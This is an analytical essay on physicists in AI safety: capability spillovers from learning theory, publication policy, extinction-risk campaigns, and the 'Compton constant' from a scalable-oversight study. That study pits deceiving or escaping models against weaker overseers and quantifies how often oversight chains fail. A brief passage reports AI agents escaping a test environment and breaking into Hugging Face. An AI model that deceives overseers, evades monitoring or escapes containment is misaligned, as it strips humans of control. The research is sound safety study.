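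Few people work on both the physics of learning and AI safety. Only one of the collaboration's 17 principal investigators, Pehlevan, is among the 20 speakers whom PrincInt's organiser names. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is an affiliate of the collaboration. Daniel Kunin, who co-wrote the learning mechanics paper, was a mentor at the hackathon and spoke at the workshop. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. A list of speakers leaves out private conversations and joint papers, so the true overlap is probably larger, but it seems unlikely to be large.

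Funding helps to explain this, because academics work on what their grants are for. The Simons Foundation pays for basic science, and the National Science Foundation pays IAIFI largely for discoveries in physics. PrincInt gets its money from organisations that want AI to be safe, and it has to show them progress on problems such as hidden triggers.

### Does better theory speed up AI?

A theory that makes training cheaper also makes it easier to build powerful AI. If it cuts the cost of a training run by 20%, a company with the same budget can afford a run 25% larger. At the Simons meeting, Pehlevan spoke about using theory to make training more efficient, and in his abstract he promised examples that industry had already adopted. Matthieu Wyart spoke about artificial languages that networks can learn from much less data if they predict something more abstract than the next token. Eva Silverstein,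 another member, told Stanford that better understanding might allow smaller networks with fewer expensive connections.

Ganguli hopes for far more than that. He estimates that a language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times as many as a person hears or reads, and he wants to close the gap. Closing even part of it would let many more groups train capable models, including groups that nobody supervises.

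The theorists mostly don't treat this as a problem. Zdeborová says in *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* (Papageorgiou, 2025) that understanding AI is key both to making it more efficient and to finding the laws behind intelligence. Ganguli wants to publish everything, because AI companies are putting up "walls of secrecy". Open research lets outsiders check what companies claim about their models, but it doesn't address worries about speed, since the companies can read the papers too.

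Safety researchers have answered more directly. When it started, Timaeus accepted that its research might speed up AI, and promised to set up ways of handling the risk. It also accepted that drawing scientists into alignment might lead them to build more capable systems. It replied that scientists were going to take an interest in AI anyway, so what mattered was when they began to help and what they worked on. This argument has the same weakness as the similar defence of publishing the scaling laws, which is that timing matters.

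One reader asked whether Timaeus would consider keeping its results private by default, in case interpretability led to dangerous systems before anyone could control them. Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that its current projects posed no significant risk. Another reader thought research like this should nearly always be published. Resolution has moved towards this second view and intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for possible misuse. Astera's *AI Safety* describes a similar policy of weighing possible harm before releasing code or results. Such reviews depend on the reviewers' guesses about what a result will lead to, which are often poor in basic research.

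A better reply may follow from Resolution's argument for theory. Its founders think tests in situations people control can't give enough confidence about how a superintelligent system will behave in situations people don't control. If they are right, safety work needs theory more than capabilities work does, because developers can use trial and error to find a good learning rate but not to find out whether a superintelligence will turn against them.

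The reply supports ARC's attempts to bound rare failures and Grosso's search for strange internal states. It gives little support to research on training schedules, where the savings go to whoever is training the largest models. So far the evidence favours the objection, because µP has helped developers train large models and no theory has yet given a safety guarantee for one. A funder who worries about this could still pay for physicists, but should ask what each project would let a developer do that trial and error would not.

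## Physicists as founders and critics of the campaign on AI extinction risk

Some physicists think nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, until scientists know how to control it. They have campaigned on the risk of human extinction from AI for more than a decade, and they often compare AI to the atomic bomb, which an earlier generation of physicists built. Other physicists think the alarm is mistaken, and a few run the companies that the campaigners want to stop.

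### From a book to a call for a ban

The British astronomer Martin Rees took up the subject early. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, counting engineered viruses and nuclear terrorism as well as AI. Yetman (2026) revisited the forecast in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. Civilization's survival so far is only a weak test of the forecast, because even odds of reaching 2100 imply about an 85% chance of reaching 2026 if the risk is the same every year.

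Around 2011, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype with a degree in theoretical physics, discussed global catastrophes in a Copenhagen taxi, according to CSER (2021). They and Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn helped to fund.

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They argued that a brain is an arrangement of particles that computes, that no physical law prevents other arrangements from computing better, and that machines that did so could improve their own design. They wrote that we would prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on AI risk.

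The argument about particles is sound, but it shows only that superintelligence is possible, not that anyone will build it. The four also had an interest in the institutes they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell advised the Cambridge centre, according to the University of Cambridge (2014), and Tegmark was just starting another of the institutes, the Future of Life Institute.

He founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute's *Our history* lists a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico for AI developers and academics, a research grant programme, and a set of AI principles from a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California. The institute also gathered signatures from 3,700 scientists supporting the 2017 United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, which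 suggests that scientists' signatures have limited influence.

In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tegmark, Tallinn and John Hopfield signed it, but no leading AI company paused. In October 2025 the institute went much further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Wilczek and John Mather, another Nobel laureate in physics, were among the first to sign the statement, which Hardin (2026) quotes in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

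The campaign became more closely tied to concern about nuclear weapons in July 2026, when Nobel laureates, AI researchers and nuclear experts met near Rome. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that they called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons. They also wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves automatically unless people can monitor and halt them. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz said at the closing press conference that AI was developing faster than people could comprehend.

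### Two laureates' warnings

On the day he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hopfield said that recent advances in AI unnerved him. As a physicist, he was uneasy about a technology that nobody understood well enough to know its limits. He mentioned ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that was invented to freeze mud under soldiers' feet but ends up freezing the oceans. Hopfield didn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. His worry is easy to defend because AI developers say they don't understand their models well.

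Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize but is not a physicist, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next few decades at 10–20%. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang") describes his dispute with Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over.

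Huang profits from AI, but he is right that no established method produced the number. Hinton's comparison also depends on the number more than he admits, since people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a rollover when they get into a car. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in November 2026.

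### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants to replace such guesses with a calculation, modeled on one from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, that the heat of an explosion might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower.

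*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, uses "Compton constant" to mean the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system. It gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

To estimate such a number, they had language models play games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and a weaker one tries to stop it. They rated the players as in chess. If the untrusted model's rating is *d* points above its overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

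1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

If the model being overseen leads by 400 Elo points, the overseer has a one in eleven chance of winning. Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but catching a cheat is so much easier than cheating that an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. With one step, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. Oversight succeeds 58% of the time with two equal steps and 68% with four, but only 46% with twenty, because there are more steps at which it can fail.

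In their own four games, when the final system was 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the best chain succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time. The highest rate was for debate, where a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The chance of failure was therefore between 48% and 91%, compared with Compton's supposed limit of 0.003%.

Engels and colleagues don't claim that these are the odds for real superintelligence. Their games were simple, they told the models to deceive, and failures at different links may not be independent.

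They also point out that a small risk adds up if people take it repeatedly. If each trial has a probability *p* of permanent loss of control and a trial happens every τ, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With one trial a year and a 10% risk each time, that chance falls to 50% in 6.6 years. With a 0.003% risk, it takes about 23,000 years.

### Why the bomb was easier to calculate

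Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected Compton's probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote in the 1970s, "it is simply impossible."

Bethe (1946) had explained why a bomb would not set off a fusion explosion in the surrounding air or water. The bomb's heavy inert parts limit the temperature of that air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of a star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the fusion of hydrogen with carbon would take millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. A small hot region also loses energy as radiation far faster than such reactions could replace it.

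The programmer Maciej Cegłowski drew the contrast with AI in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), saying that physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. In his own account, Bethe considered it safe to extrapolate nuclear theory to energies below those in the laboratory, but urged caution about higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in". Calculating the Compton constant requires extrapolating upwards, from today's models to much more capable ones. It also has to be done without a natural superintelligence for comparison, whereas Bethe could compare his results with the stars.

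Good theory doesn't prevent every mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to release the equivalent of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that most of its lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion.

According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark puts the danger from superintelligence at 90%. Results from four games can't support that figure. His request that every company calculate and publish its own estimate is more useful, because they would have to state their assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, suggests research on measuring how reliable such chains of oversight are.

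The physicists at Los Alamos settled the question of atmospheric ignition by showing that energy losses would exceed gains even under assumptions that favoured ignition, not by estimating a probability. For AI, the equivalent would be a bound on dangerous behaviour like the one Greenspan and colleagues hope for, and nobody has one.

### Physicists who disagree

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, agrees that physics allows thinking machines. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anyone who can create new explanations can in principle understand anything that can be understood. People can already do this, so a machine might think faster or remember more, but it couldn't be as far above us as we are above ants. He has also argued that such a machine would be a person, and that trying to enslave it would be the real danger.

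This directly challenges Tegmark, who in October 2026 called superintelligence a new species and said that people keep horses because they are useful or likeable but destroy ants that get in the way (InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026)). Deutsch may be right about understanding, but speed alone could make a machine dangerous. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than everyone else would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

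Roger Penrose, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2020, rejects the 2014 article's argument about particles, at least for computers. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove, so the brain must use physics that no computer can reproduce. Most critics reply that he assumes mathematicians' reasoning is free of contradictions. Even if he is right, a machine doesn't need the kind of understanding he describes to do harm. Hinton and Tegmark both point to a 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

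Sean Carroll, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, argued on his podcast in 2023 that language models don't model the world and have no goals of their own, so it is misleading to talk about their "values". The belief-state experiments are evidence against his claim about world models, at least for small networks. His claim about goals is a useful warning against treating models as people, but a system can steer toward a harmful result without wanting anything.

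### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing and later wrote a book on neural networks, shares the campaigners' alarm but thinks they often emphasize the wrong problem. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) argues that the problem is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not anyone controls it, since even a perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult.

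His main fear is that someone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that lets a small group do catastrophic damage, perhaps with a new virus. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up the search. If he is right, a method for controlling AI would solve only part of the problem, and a low Compton constant would not rule out this kind of catastrophe.

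Nielsen admits that he can't prove the danger from AI as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did when they warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. They could say which materials would split and how a chain reaction would follow. He says that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. The difficulty is real, but anyone could give the same excuse for any alarm, so it isn't evidence for his.

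### Does physics count as expertise?

Nielsen thinks physicists and chemists take extinction risk more seriously than many economists do because they have a better feel for what may be hidden in the physical world. For example, two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when brought together in the right way, which would sound absurd to someone who had never heard of nuclear physics. He adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about economics, which also matters for predicting what companies will build.

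One of his examples, Admiral William Leahy, shows the limits of expertise in a neighbouring field. Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Physicists are well qualified to judge what is physically possible and whether a safety calculation can be trusted. But the probability of extinction also depends on how AI systems behave and on what companies and governments do, and a prize for work on the strong nuclear force doesn't qualify someone to judge those. The signatures of Wilczek and Mather on the 2025 statement, which actors and Prince Harry also signed, add more prestige than evidence. Hopfield and Tegmark have a stronger claim to expertise because they have worked on neural networks, and Hinton's claim is stronger still.

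### Stopping AI or building it

Engels and colleagues cite a risk estimate of 10–20% by Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and runs Anthropic. Hinton gives the same range. The physicists who campaign for a ban and those who build the systems disagree mainly about whether a ban could work, rather than about the size of the risk.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if a careful company stays in the race and 30% if it drops out, but only 2% if its support helps bring about a ban that holds. Dropping out to campaign for the ban is then the better choice if the ban has more than about a 36% chance of succeeding. Two people who agree on these risks should therefore make opposite choices if one puts the ban's chances at 10% and the other at 60%. Founders of AI companies have a strong financial incentive to believe the lower estimate.

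Tallinn co-founded two of the main organisations studying extinction risk and signed the pause letter, but he also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, an AI developer, in 2021.

The Manhattan Project's physicists faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. AI companies have no such news about their competitors. In July 2026, Clarke reports, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress.
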